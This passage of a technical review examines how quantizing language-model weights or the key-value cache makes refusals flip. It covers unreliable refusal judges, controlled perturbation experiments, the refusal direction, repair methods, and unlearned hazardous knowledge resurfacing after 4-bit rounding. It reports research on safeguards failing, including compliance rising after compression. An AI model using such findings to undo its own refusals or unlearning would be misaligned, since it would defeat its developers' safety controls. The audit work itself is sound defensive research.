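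Sampling makes refusals unstable even without quantization. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, models refused under some combinations and complied under others. In Prasad and Pal's experiment, the rate of such flips reached 53.0% for vulnerable models at a temperature of 1, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and a high temperature together did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and often less.

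### Unreliable judges

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both builds can hide part of a real change. A judge whose mistakes depend on the build can create a change that never happened. Abbas and colleagues express this with a formula for the measured refusal rate:

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

Here π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the judge labels correctly, and c is the share of other replies that it labels correctly. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests both before and after quantization, and the judge never labels other replies as refusals (c = 1). If quantization changes the wording of refusals so that s falls from 90% to 80%, the measured refusal rate falls from 81% to 72%.

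Judges that search for set phrases are especially prone to error. In a sample that Abbas and colleagues labelled by hand, a typical list of 30 phrases caught only a third of the refusals. One family of models wrote curly apostrophes, which did not match the straight ones in the list. Other refusals began after the first 200 characters, where the search stopped. The sample deliberately over-represented these two problems, but even without them the list caught only 60% of refusals.

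With a corrected phrase search, refusals across the eight models fell by an average of 4.7 points in NF4. After correction with the human labels, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. The two figures differ partly because a reply can fail to refuse without giving any real help. The human labels are also imperfect, since there were only 100 of them and the two annotators often disagreed before settling on final labels.

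In Kadadekar's study, the quantized builds that refused less also tended to begin their refusals in more varied ways, which makes phrase matching less reliable. For one build of Mistral 7B, phrase matching and an AI judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The choice of measure also affects which builds look dangerous. A Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2 1B counts as one of the nine because it lost 13.6 points on the study's direct refusal measure, but by the AI judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points. The largest losses appear on both measures, with changes of over 50 points in AWQ and GPTQ builds by the judge's labels. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 89.9% of labels.

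Agnihotri and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful compliance from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of its replies that were repetitive and incoherent also rose, from 3.1% to 42.0%. When asked for an insult, the model kept repeating the word "insinuating". The judge may have counted many such replies as compliance, though they would be useless to anyone seeking help with a crime.

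### Small samples and opposite changes

Agnihotri and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-4B, which stayed coherent, to test whether different kinds of behaviour degrade together. Each row of the table comes from 300 prompts.

| Behaviour | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handles everyday requests well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
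| Agrees to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

In INT4, deception rose by 11 points while instruction-following barely changed, so a developer could not have inferred one from the other. The refusal results are weaker evidence. If a fifth of the outcomes changed at random, the formula √(c / n) gives a typical net shift of 2.6 points for 300 prompts. The 4.3-point rise in harmful compliance and the 3.7-point fall with AWQ could therefore both be chance. The larger rise in deception is harder to attribute to chance.

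Averages can also conceal changes in opposite directions. Abbas and colleagues report both the net shift in refusals and the churn, the share of prompts whose outcome changed, so we can calculate how many prompts moved each way. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the net shift was 18.5 points and the churn 28.1%, which means the model stopped refusing 23.3% of the prompts and started refusing 4.8%. With 520 prompts, changes in random directions would typically produce a net shift of only 2.3 points, so this model did become less likely to refuse. Gemma 3 1B stopped refusing 12.0% of the prompts and started refusing 5.8%, so new refusals offset nearly half of the lost ones.

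In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) criticize earlier audits for relying on average bias scores and for comparing only two precisions. Hua and colleagues' results support the first criticism. On one set of conversations, up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased even though the average did not change significantly. When average bias did change significantly, it rose about as often as it fell.

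The margin rule explains much of this pattern. Answers that the original model was unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers flipped. The effects also varied by social group within a single model, with bias worsening by as much as 18.6% for one group and improving by as much as 14.1% for another. Chance probably exaggerates these figures because they are the extremes among many groups.

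Al Hakim and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that quantization consistently makes models less fair. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B scored better after quantization with each of the five methods on a test that combines a model's language ability with its freedom from stereotypes.

### Compressing the stored conversation

In a long conversation, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens (the key-value cache) can take up more memory than anything else, so operators compress them too. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) describes this as a production default in several inference engines. Compressing the cache leaves the weights at 16 bits, so an audit of the weights alone would miss its effects.

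Xu and colleagues tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. For each one they measured a flip rate:

flip rate = (prompts refused with a 16-bit cache but answered with a compressed one) / (all prompts refused with a 16-bit cache).

This figure counts only changes from refusal to compliance. Random changes in responses would raise it even if equally many prompts changed from compliance to refusal, so it is not comparable with the net shifts above.

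The models began to fail at very different precisions. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen 2.5 7B stopped refusing 90.3% of the AdvBench prompts it had previously refused, compared with 15.2% for Mistral 7B and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.8% at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2 bits. Larger models could also fail, and Qwen 2.5 72B reached 98.4% at 2 bits.

Xu and colleagues call the loss of refusals silent because ordinary quality measures can miss it. This is true of Mistral 7B, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by only 3%. But any basic quality test would have caught the problem in Qwen 2.5 7B, because at 6 bits its perplexity was already about 1,800 times normal and its instruction-following score had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%.

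Most of these experiments simulated the compression by rounding the cached numbers and converting them back. A test with vLLM's FP8 cache shows that the problem also occurs in real serving software. Qwen 2.5 7B flipped 30.3% of its refusals with the E5M2 format and 7.1% with E4M3, compared with 0.2% for a simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced levels. E5M2 has one fewer fraction bit than E4M3, so it rounds most numbers more coarsely.

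The damage was sometimes more than a shift towards compliance. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 1.5 9B largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85.2% of safe ones, up from 2.0%.

Xu and colleagues trace the differences between models to outliers. Each number in a key or value vector belongs to a channel, and a few channels contain much larger numbers than the rest. If all channels share a scale, the smaller ones lose most of their information. To test whether refusals depend on those smaller channels, Xu and colleagues compressed the most sensitive layer twice, once with a single scale for the whole layer and once with a separate scale for each channel. They then calculated

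reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with one scale).

Separate scales prevented all the flips in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen 2.5 7B they reduced flips by 54.5%, which suggests that refusals in that model partly depend on the outlier channels themselves.

### Repairs

Chen and colleagues' repair, Q-resafe, uses the original model to retrain the quantized one. Both models answer the same prompts, and the original's reply is treated as the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the quantized model to make the original's reply more likely and its own less likely. To limit side effects, Q-resafe updates only the weights that most affect the model's predictions. It estimates each weight's effect by multiplying the weight by its gradient.

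Q-resafe cut attack success on a 4-bit Llama 2 7B from 42.2% to 1.8% when it updated 60% of the weights. Updating only 20% left the rate at 13.9%, and updating all of them gave 1.6%. In a separate comparison on a QLoRA build, ordinary DPO and Q-resafe both reached 2.4%, but DPO took 3.8 GPU hours and Q-resafe took 1.2. Selecting which weights to update therefore saves time, while the safety gain comes from the preference training.

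Developers can also repair a quantized model without retraining it, by keeping the weights most important for safety at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues did this with a 4-bit AWQ build and reduced attack success from 42.4% to 25.0%, almost the same as the original model's 25.1%. If they used their default of protecting 60% of the weights, the build would average about 11 bits per weight and lose most of the memory saving.

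Al Hakim and colleagues' version, critical weight protection, gives each weight a score:

safety score = (sensitivity on safety examples) − β × (sensitivity on ordinary text).

Sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the loss. Subtracting the term for ordinary ability, weighted by β, favours weights that matter specifically for safety over those that matter for everything. The method adds a similar score for fairness, then keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits.

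For the key-value cache, Xu and colleagues either keep some layers at 16 bits or give each group of 64 channels its own scale. The percentages in the table are flip rates on AdvBench.

| Model and cache | Repair | Before | After | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 4-bit | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2-bit | A scale for every 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | about 3% |
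| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | A scale for every 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% | about 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |

The wrong repair may not help. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale left Qwen 2.5 7B at 88.2%, and in one test it made Llama 3.1 8B flip more often. Xu and colleagues say they can pick the right repair for each model from their reduction measure and a count of the sensitive layers, using about 35 minutes of GPU time. But the repairs they report do not always follow this rule. For Yi 1.5 9B, the rule calls for smaller groups and for keeping the most sensitive layer at 16 bits, whereas the reported repair uses only smaller groups. The before-and-after results are therefore better supported than the claim that the rule can predict them. An operator would still need to test the repaired model.

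### Gaps in the evidence

None of the audits of weight quantization in the comparison table includes a frontier model, and the largest model size they report is 14 billion weights. They mostly cover older 4-bit methods and leave out MXFP4 and NVFP4. Refusal tests cannot show whether quantization brings back knowledge that a developer has tried to remove.

Most of the safety tests use single requests in English. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested Korean and Arabic and found that safety deteriorated more in languages other than English. Xu and colleagues tested conversations with several turns, such as ones that gradually build trust. In these conversations, a 4-bit cache made Qwen 2.5 7B lose 75% of its refusals, while Mistral 7B lost none. Mistral had lost 15.2% on single requests, so a model's results on one kind of test may not predict its results on the other.

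None of the audits in this section measured harmful actions by agents that use software tools. This gap could matter, because in Patodiya's experiments reusing a cache changed far more of an agent's transcripts when the weights were quantized.

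## Matched-perturbation experiments: is it the rounding error or any disturbance of that size?

The audits disagree about whether 4-bit builds refuse less often than their originals, and comparing a model only with its quantized versions cannot explain why. Any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding may shift a given model's refusal rate in the same direction, with the direction varying between models. A developer could then test one 4-bit build to learn roughly what to expect from the others. Alternatively, the direction may depend on the exact pattern of the rounding error, so refusals could rise in one 4-bit build of a model and fall in another.

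Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The behaviour of two of them shifted at 4 bits. To the weights of those two, Kaya added artificial errors that were as large as the rounding errors but arranged differently.

### Building errors of the same size

Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, which is the quantized weights minus W. The four weights used earlier to explain quantization had errors of 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 when quantized to whole-number levels. The table shows Kaya's controls applied to these weights.

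| Version | How it is made | The four weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | W | 0.42, −0.19, 0.05, −0.02 |
| Real rounding | W + E | 0.42, −0.18, 0.06, 0 |
| Mirror image | W − E | 0.42, −0.20, 0.04, −0.04 |
| Shuffled | W + the same errors in another order | 0.44, −0.19, 0.06, −0.01 |
| Gaussian | W + random noise as large as E | 0.432, −0.208, 0.054, −0.031 |
| Half | W + E/2 | 0.42, −0.185, 0.055, −0.01 |
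| Double | W + 2E | 0.42, −0.17, 0.07, 0.02 |

An error's size here means its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is about 0.0245 for the real, mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions. Kaya matched the norm in every row of every weight matrix that the 4-bit build rounds. The control models all ran in BF16. As a check, Kaya also ran W + E in BF16 and got results within 1.4 percentage points of the real 4-bit builds'.

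The mirror image is useful because of a standard approximation. If f is the rate at which a model complies and a is the scale of the error, then for small errors

f(W + aE) ≈ f(W) + a × s + a² × c.

Reversing the error flips the sign of the s term, which depends on the error's direction, but leaves the c term unchanged. If a model complied more after any disturbance, both the real error and the reversed error would raise compliance. Averaging over many random errors also cancels the s term, leaving the model's general response to disturbance.

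### Churn, net shift and the 8-bit null

Kaya's main test used 562 harmful requests. Each response began with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply from a modified copy of the model that does not refuse, and the tested model continued from there. An AI judge then labelled each continuation as harmful or not. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, so this "forced start" should make a loss of refusal easiest to detect.

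Kaya used greedy decoding and regenerated 100 replies from the same weights. Every token matched, so differences between builds came from the weights. A changed reply does not necessarily mean that quantization made the model more or less safe, so Kaya used an 8-bit build as a null, a comparison that should show no real effect.

The 8-bit builds were nearly as likely as the originals to produce the originals' replies to 200 harmless prompts. Even so, only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' exactly, and the judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% in Llama and 3.0% in Qwen3-4B. Despite this churn in labels, the net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and all three margins of error included zero. Many forced-start replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a tiny disturbance can tip them either way.

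Counting the outcomes in pairs makes the difference visible. (The 8-bit counts follow from Kaya's percentages.)

| Build | Harmful in both | Only in the original | Only in the quantized build | In neither | Churn | Net shift (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | 76 | 25 | 29 | 432 | 9.6% | +0.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | 68 | 33 | 68 | 393 | 18.0% | +6.2 | 0.0006 |
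| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 120 | 52 | 52 | 338 | 18.5% | 0.0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit | 32 | 27 | 18 | 485 | 8.0% | −1.6 | 0.23 |

The 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama changed almost the same number of labels, 101 and 104. Llama's changes were evenly split between those towards harm and those away from it, while Qwen2.5-3B's went towards harm about twice as often as away.

The exact McNemar test measures how surprising such a split is. It ignores prompts with the same outcome in both builds, because they carry no information about direction. If quantization had no preferred direction, each of Qwen2.5-3B's 101 changed labels would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 33 to 68 is

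p = 2 × [C(101, 0) + C(101, 1) + … + C(101, 33)] / 2^101 ≈ 0.00064,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 101 prompts. Kaya tested three models, and the Holm correction for multiple tests multiplies the smallest p-value by three, giving 0.0019.

Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. The standard error of the shift is about 1.8 points when both builds answer the same 562 prompts, and would be about 2.4 points if each answered a separate set of 562.

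With a churn of c on n prompts, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 2.8 × √(c / n). At a churn of 18%, that is 5 points for Kaya's 562 prompts and 12 points for a 100-prompt test such as JailbreakBench. A small audit can therefore easily miss a shift as large as Qwen2.5-3B's. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* gives a template for setting the smallest detectable shift before an audit begins. It also warns that changing the prompt template moved MMLU scores by 2 to 10 points, at least as much as the largest quantization effect it observed.

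### Two shifts in opposite directions

The judge rated 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies harmful, compared with 24.2% of the 4-bit build's. Kaya labeled replies by hand, without knowing which build wrote each one, and found an increase of 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6.0 to 33.4 points.

The larger figure is less certain than it looks. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's two labels differed. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them, and only the original's was in 9. The difference accounts for 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs on which the judge's labels agreed. Twenty-five of these represented the 393 prompts where the judge labelled neither reply harmful, so each could move the estimate by 2.8 points.

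Part of the gap between the judge and the human labels comes from a limit of 128 tokens per reply. In Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build, 85% of replies reached that limit. Many began like a refusal, started to comply and were then cut off. Kaya counted these as harmful, while the judge tended to require that the harmful content appear. Tripling the limit on 150 of the prompts did not remove the increase, which was 4.0 points before and 6.0 after. The evidence for an increase is therefore good, but its size depends on what counts as harm, and only one person labelled the replies.

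In a "free start" test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and began their own replies. Llama complied with 45.0% of them in BF16 and 34.8% at 4 bits, a fall of 10.3 points. Of the 67 labels that changed, 54 changed to refusal (p = 0.00000045). The 8-bit build's compliance rate fell by 1.3 points, again within the margin of error.

Llama's 4-bit build refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak 5.7 points more often than before, but refused plainly worded safe requests at about the same rate, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Kaya had not planned the jailbreak-style comparison in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main tests.

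Qwen3-4B's shift in the free-start test was +3.8 points, which was not significant after correction, down from +10.0 on an earlier set of 200 prompts. Llama's shift also shrank, from −14.5 points on the earlier set to −10.3 on the new one. Effects selected because they are large usually shrink when researchers test them again, which is why Kaya held back the second set.

A general loss of ability does not explain these results. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more likelihood on harmless replies than any other working quantized build that Kaya compared on this measure, but its forced-start shift was only −0.7 points. Instead, it failed to stop and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts.

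### What the controls showed

The table compares the real 4-bit shifts with those of the artificial errors, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more compliance.

| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
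| Average of the six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The random errors produced an average shift close to zero, and the mirror-image error moved each model in the opposite direction from the real error. Neither mirror shift was significant on its own, but both differed clearly from the real shifts. Half the difference between the real and mirror shifts gives the part that changes sign with the error (s in the formula above), which is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama. The part that does not change sign is −3.3 points for Llama, so up to a third of its shift may come from a general tendency to refuse more when disturbed.

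Compliance also changed almost in proportion to the size of the error. Applying half of Llama's error lowered compliance by 5.8 points but made the original model's harmless replies only 0.005 nats per token less likely, a 0.5% rise in perplexity. A quality check would probably miss a rise that small, which supports Kadadekar's conclusion that good quality scores cannot replace safety tests.

Kaya calls both shifts "rounding-specific". Their direction does depend on the pattern of the error, but the experiment does not show that rounding errors are more dangerous than random ones. Among seven errors of equal size (one real and six random), the real one had a one-in-seven chance of producing the largest shift even if rounding errors have no special effect. Kaya also chose these two cases for the controls because their shifts were large. Individual random errors moved Llama by as much as 7.3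 points, and the shuffled ones averaged almost half the real shift. The margins of error account for the choice of prompts but not for the small number of random draws. It would take dozens of draws per model to tell whether real rounding errors cause larger shifts than random ones.

The results fit a simpler account, in which each build has one fixed error whose effect on refusal is as hard to predict as a random draw. Other quantizers gave different results at similar bit widths. AWQ raised compliance by 4.8 points in Qwen2.5-3B, close to the default method's effect, but by only 1.0 point in Llama. GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. Q4_K_M had no significant effect on compliance in either model (−1.2 and +2.5 points), though it changed 15.8% and 11.5% of labels. It had also caused little change in Kadadekar's audit. Q4_K_M's extra bits do not explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B,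 because another build with 5 bits per weight raised compliance by 4.1 points.

Different quantization methods tend to degrade the same texts most. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on the same inputs. Testing one quantized build can therefore help identify fragile prompts, but Kaya's results suggest that it cannot predict whether another build's refusal rate will rise or fall.

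### The refusal direction

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Arditi and others (2024) found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in this space. Researchers can estimate the direction by subtracting the average state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing it makes the model stop refusing. If h is the state and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

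projection = h · r

measures how far the state lies along the refusal direction.

This suggests that the rounding in quantization could weaken refusal by suppressing the refusal direction. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives this explanation for an example with Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which the 16-bit model refused a harmful request and the NF4 build complied. One changed reply cannot establish that explanation, because even Kaya's 8-bit builds changed individual labels.

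Kaya measured the projection at the point where each model begins to generate. In the forced-start test, 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.80, while the mirror image of the rounding error raised it by 0.13. Half the rounding error lowered it by 0.36, and double the error lowered it by 2.16. These results fit the account. However, one Gaussian error lowered the projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, and neither made the model more compliant. In the free-start test, the 4-bit build's projection fell further, by 1.42, but its behaviour did not shift significantly. Across 15 builds, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44, which was not significant.

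Llama's correlation was slightly stronger (−0.54 across 14 builds) and barely statistically significant. But doubling the error, which made Llama refuse the most, moved the projection in the direction associated with compliance. A developer therefore cannot use this projection instead of testing the replies.

A single number may leave out too much of what determines a refusal. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* describes models that range from concentrating refusal in one direction to spreading it over several, and attributes the difference to post-training. The refusal direction can also persist while behaviour changes. Kaya cites work by Chhabra and Khalili in which 8-bit and AWQ quantization left the direction almost unchanged.

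### Does rounding act like noise on other decisions?

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison earlier for general ability in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* They added artificial errors, matched in norm to 8-bit rounding errors, to the weights and activations of four models and tested how well the models predicted the last word of a passage. Random noise harmed the BLOOM models about as much as real rounding did. The LLaMA models lost much more accuracy with random noise than with real rounding, which lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy by less than 3 points.

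The damage depended heavily on which numbers the noise fell on, and hardly at all on whether the noise was Gaussian, uniform or of constant size with random signs. Errors that grew with the size of each number did the least damage, while errors concentrated on small numbers almost destroyed the models. Gong and colleagues used this finding to design a format with finer steps near zero. On the 66-billion-weight OPT model, it raised 8-bit accuracy from 0.84% to 82.49%, compared with 83.01% at full precision. The pattern of an error can therefore affect a model's ability as well as its refusals.

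Larger comparisons find that compression changes about as many token choices as generic noise does. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 models. Her first-order theory builds on the margin rule and says that, for small disturbances,

share of tokens that flip ≈ ½ × (density of near-ties) × (average change in the gap between the top two tokens).

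If 10% of positions fall within each unit of gap near zero and the average change is 0.2, about 1% of tokens flip. This is half of 10% × 0.2, because only a change that narrows the gap can cause a flip. Felicio found that compression narrowed the gap at fragile positions about half the time (50.4%). After she adjusted for how much each method changed the output probabilities overall, every method moved the gap 91.5% to 100.5% as much as Gaussian weight noise did.

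This is consistent with the high churn Kaya found and does not rule out the net shifts. Felicio counted changed tokens of every kind, and many small changes with no common direction can occur alongside a consistent shift in the few tokens that begin a refusal. She also notes that two methods can change the same number of decisions but cause different amounts of harm.

Kaya describes a separate first-order theory of refusals from Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared random weight noise with real 4-bit errors, looking only at the first token of the reply. The noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that broke were the ones that were weakest in the original model. This is some evidence that real rounding errors affect refusals differently from random noise. But Razan and Shivam did not test mirrored or shuffled errors, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of an error's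 direction from that of other features of its pattern.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) offer a different explanation. According to Kaya, they studied sixteen models and concluded that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. Shrinkage alone cannot change a decision, however, since a lead of 1.0 that shrinks to 0.8 is still a lead. It can only bring a choice close enough to a tie for some other disturbance to change it.

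Two later studies limit how much shrinkage can explain. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the idea on a model with 421 million weights that chooses between named options, and found that margins moved by roughly the same amount regardless of their size. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found shrinkage in reward models, which score replies during training, but accounting for it did not improve their predictions of which decisions would flip.

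In Shewale and colleagues' simpler noise model, the chance that a decision flips is Φ(−|m| / σ), where m is the original margin, σ is the typical change that quantization makes to it, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A margin of σ gives a 16% chance, and a margin of 2σ gives 2.3%. The formula predicted somewhat too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer. It predicted too few in two of six tests on chat models acting as judges, including one in which the judge changed 37.6% of its decisions.

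The reward models also show how balanced churn can become harmful when someone selects inputs to exploit it. On an ordinary benchmark, one 4-bit reward model got 60 comparisons newly wrong and 59 newly right. When Shewale and colleagues used persuasive wrong answers to maths problems, simple 4-bit rounding made reward models with fewer than 8 billion weights newly wrong 146 times and newly right 54 times. Each wrong decision was more likely to flip than each right one, so they attribute the imbalance to the models having started with many more right decisions. The same could happen to a model that refuses almost every harmful request, because it has far more refusals to lose than to gain. In a second family of reward models, simple rounding again shifted decisions towards the wrong answers, but NF4 had the opposite effect.

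## Whether removed knowledge stays removed, and internal monitors keep working, after quantization

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help with a harmful request. Some developers also try to remove the knowledge the model would need to help. Retraining from scratch without the relevant text would do this but costs too much, so they use unlearning instead. Unlearning is a short period of further training meant to make a model lose particular text or hazardous knowledge while keeping its other abilities.

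The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but makes smaller changes once the text is unlikely enough. Either method can ruin a model, so developers usually also continue ordinary training on text the model should retain, or penalize departures from the original model's predictions on that text.

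### How rounding can undo unlearning

Unlearning uses low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights barely move. Suppose a 4-bit quantizer rounds weights to multiples of 0.02, and unlearning adds 0.001 to every weight.

| Original weight | After unlearning | Original, rounded | Unlearned, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
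| 0.0295 | 0.0305 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The third weight crosses the boundary at 0.03, so its rounded value changes. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, 5% of them (0.001 / 0.02) will cross one, and the other 95% will round to the same values as before. An 8-bit step is about 16 times smaller, so 80% would cross.

Each weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by 0.02, 20 times as far as unlearning moved it, so the average change over all the weights is still 0.001. Rounding has replaced many small, coordinated changes with a few large, scattered ones, which may or may not have the same effect. Counting the unchanged weights cannot show whether they do, so researchers have to test the quantized model.

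### The first demonstration

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first showed, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, that quantization can bring unlearned text back. They tested gradient ascent and NPO, each alone and with each of the two safeguards, on MUSE, a benchmark with one part based on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels. A copying score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the unwanted text, and a knowledge score measures how well the model answers questions about that text.

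Models unlearned with a safeguard kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. At 8 bits, the results were close to those at full precision. AWQ and GPTQ did no better than simple rounding at keeping the knowledge removed.

These percentages appear to compare each model with the original at the same precision. For example, gradient ascent with the drift penalty cut the copying score on the novels from 99.8 to 13.0, so 13% remained. At 4 bits the score was 75.6, which is 89% of the quantized original's 85.3.

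The same method had also damaged the model's knowledge of the news articles it was supposed to keep. Quantization raised the score for that knowledge from 23.1 to 45.8, close to the original model's 48.2 after quantization. Random rounding errors would be unlikely to improve a model this much, so this is strong evidence that quantization had largely restored the original model.

The recovery was uneven, however. When the safeguard was continued training, the copying score on the novels rose only from 0 to 17.9, compared with 13.6 for a quantized model that had never trained on them. Gradient ascent with no safeguard left the model unable to answer questions about anything, which is the only reason its unlearning appeared to survive quantization completely.

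To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues use a higher learning rate but update only the parts of the model that most affect the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with the drift penalty, this cut the 4-bit copying score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but also lowered the score on retained text from 51.3 to 35.5. For NPO with the same penalty, it stopped most of the copying, but the knowledge score was 36.9, slightly higher than the 34.2 without the remedy.

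### Newer unlearning methods

*QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured how far unlearning moves the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model. The average change was 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change, probably because BF16 rounding had already hidden the smallest updates, as it does in reinforcement learning. After quantization to 4 bits, over 99.9% of the weights had the same value as they did before unlearning. The quantizer was unusually coarse, with a step of 0.268, which would round most weights to one or two values. But even with a step of 0.02, an average change of 0.00003 would change the rounded value of only about 0.15% of weights.

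QUAIL's training pushes each logit on the unwanted text at least 0.5 away from its original value. Mishra and Mehreen argue that this makes the weight changes large enough to survive rounding. That does not follow, because thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit.

The paper's results on the news articles do not support its abstract's claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the unprotected method had a copying score of 24.4 and a knowledge score of 49.5, while ten settings of QUAIL had copying scores from 24.2 to 37.0 and knowledge scores from 47.4 to 53.1. With the setting the paper highlights, the model had forgotten little even at 16 bits.

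*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has better results. The method finds layers important for recalling facts and trains them to represent the unwanted topic differently, while filtering out updates that would affect other topics. Fang and colleagues tested it on MUSE and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity on which guessing would score 25%. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

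| Model | WMDP: original | KUDA, BF16 | KUDA, 4-bit | MMLU: original | KUDA, BF16 | KUDA, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 51.6% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 26.3% | 25.2% | 63.3% | 60.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.5% | 27.1% | 25.6% | 73.0% | 68.9% | 65.1% |

Quantization did not bring the hazardous knowledge back in any of the three models. It lowered the Llama model's general knowledge score by 7.7 points, but without a score for the original model after quantization, it is unclear how much of that drop would have happened without unlearning. Fang and colleagues did not test any competing method under quantization, so the results do not show that KUDA's design is the reason the unlearning survived.

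*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) compared seven methods at 4 bits. The paper's own method, MASC, lowers an unwanted token's logit only while it exceeds the logits of the most likely alternatives by a clear margin, and stops training once enough tokens no longer have that margin. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and RMU pushes the model's internal state on the unwanted text towards a random pattern. Each cell gives the score at full precision, then at 4 bits.

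| Method | News: copying | News: knowledge | Novels: copying | Novels: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.3 → 46.4 | 66.5 → 54.3 | 99.7 → 94.0 | 47.1 → 38.1 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.3 → 20.1 | 32.6 → 35.4 | 14.5 → 14.0 | 30.3 → 24.4 |
| NPO with drift penalty | 6.3 → 39.4 | 51.8 → 52.2 | 0 → 49.2 | 23.3 → 36.0 |
| SimNPO | 8.0 → 37.6 | 45.8 → 48.8 | 0 → 71.3 | 0 → 34.0 |
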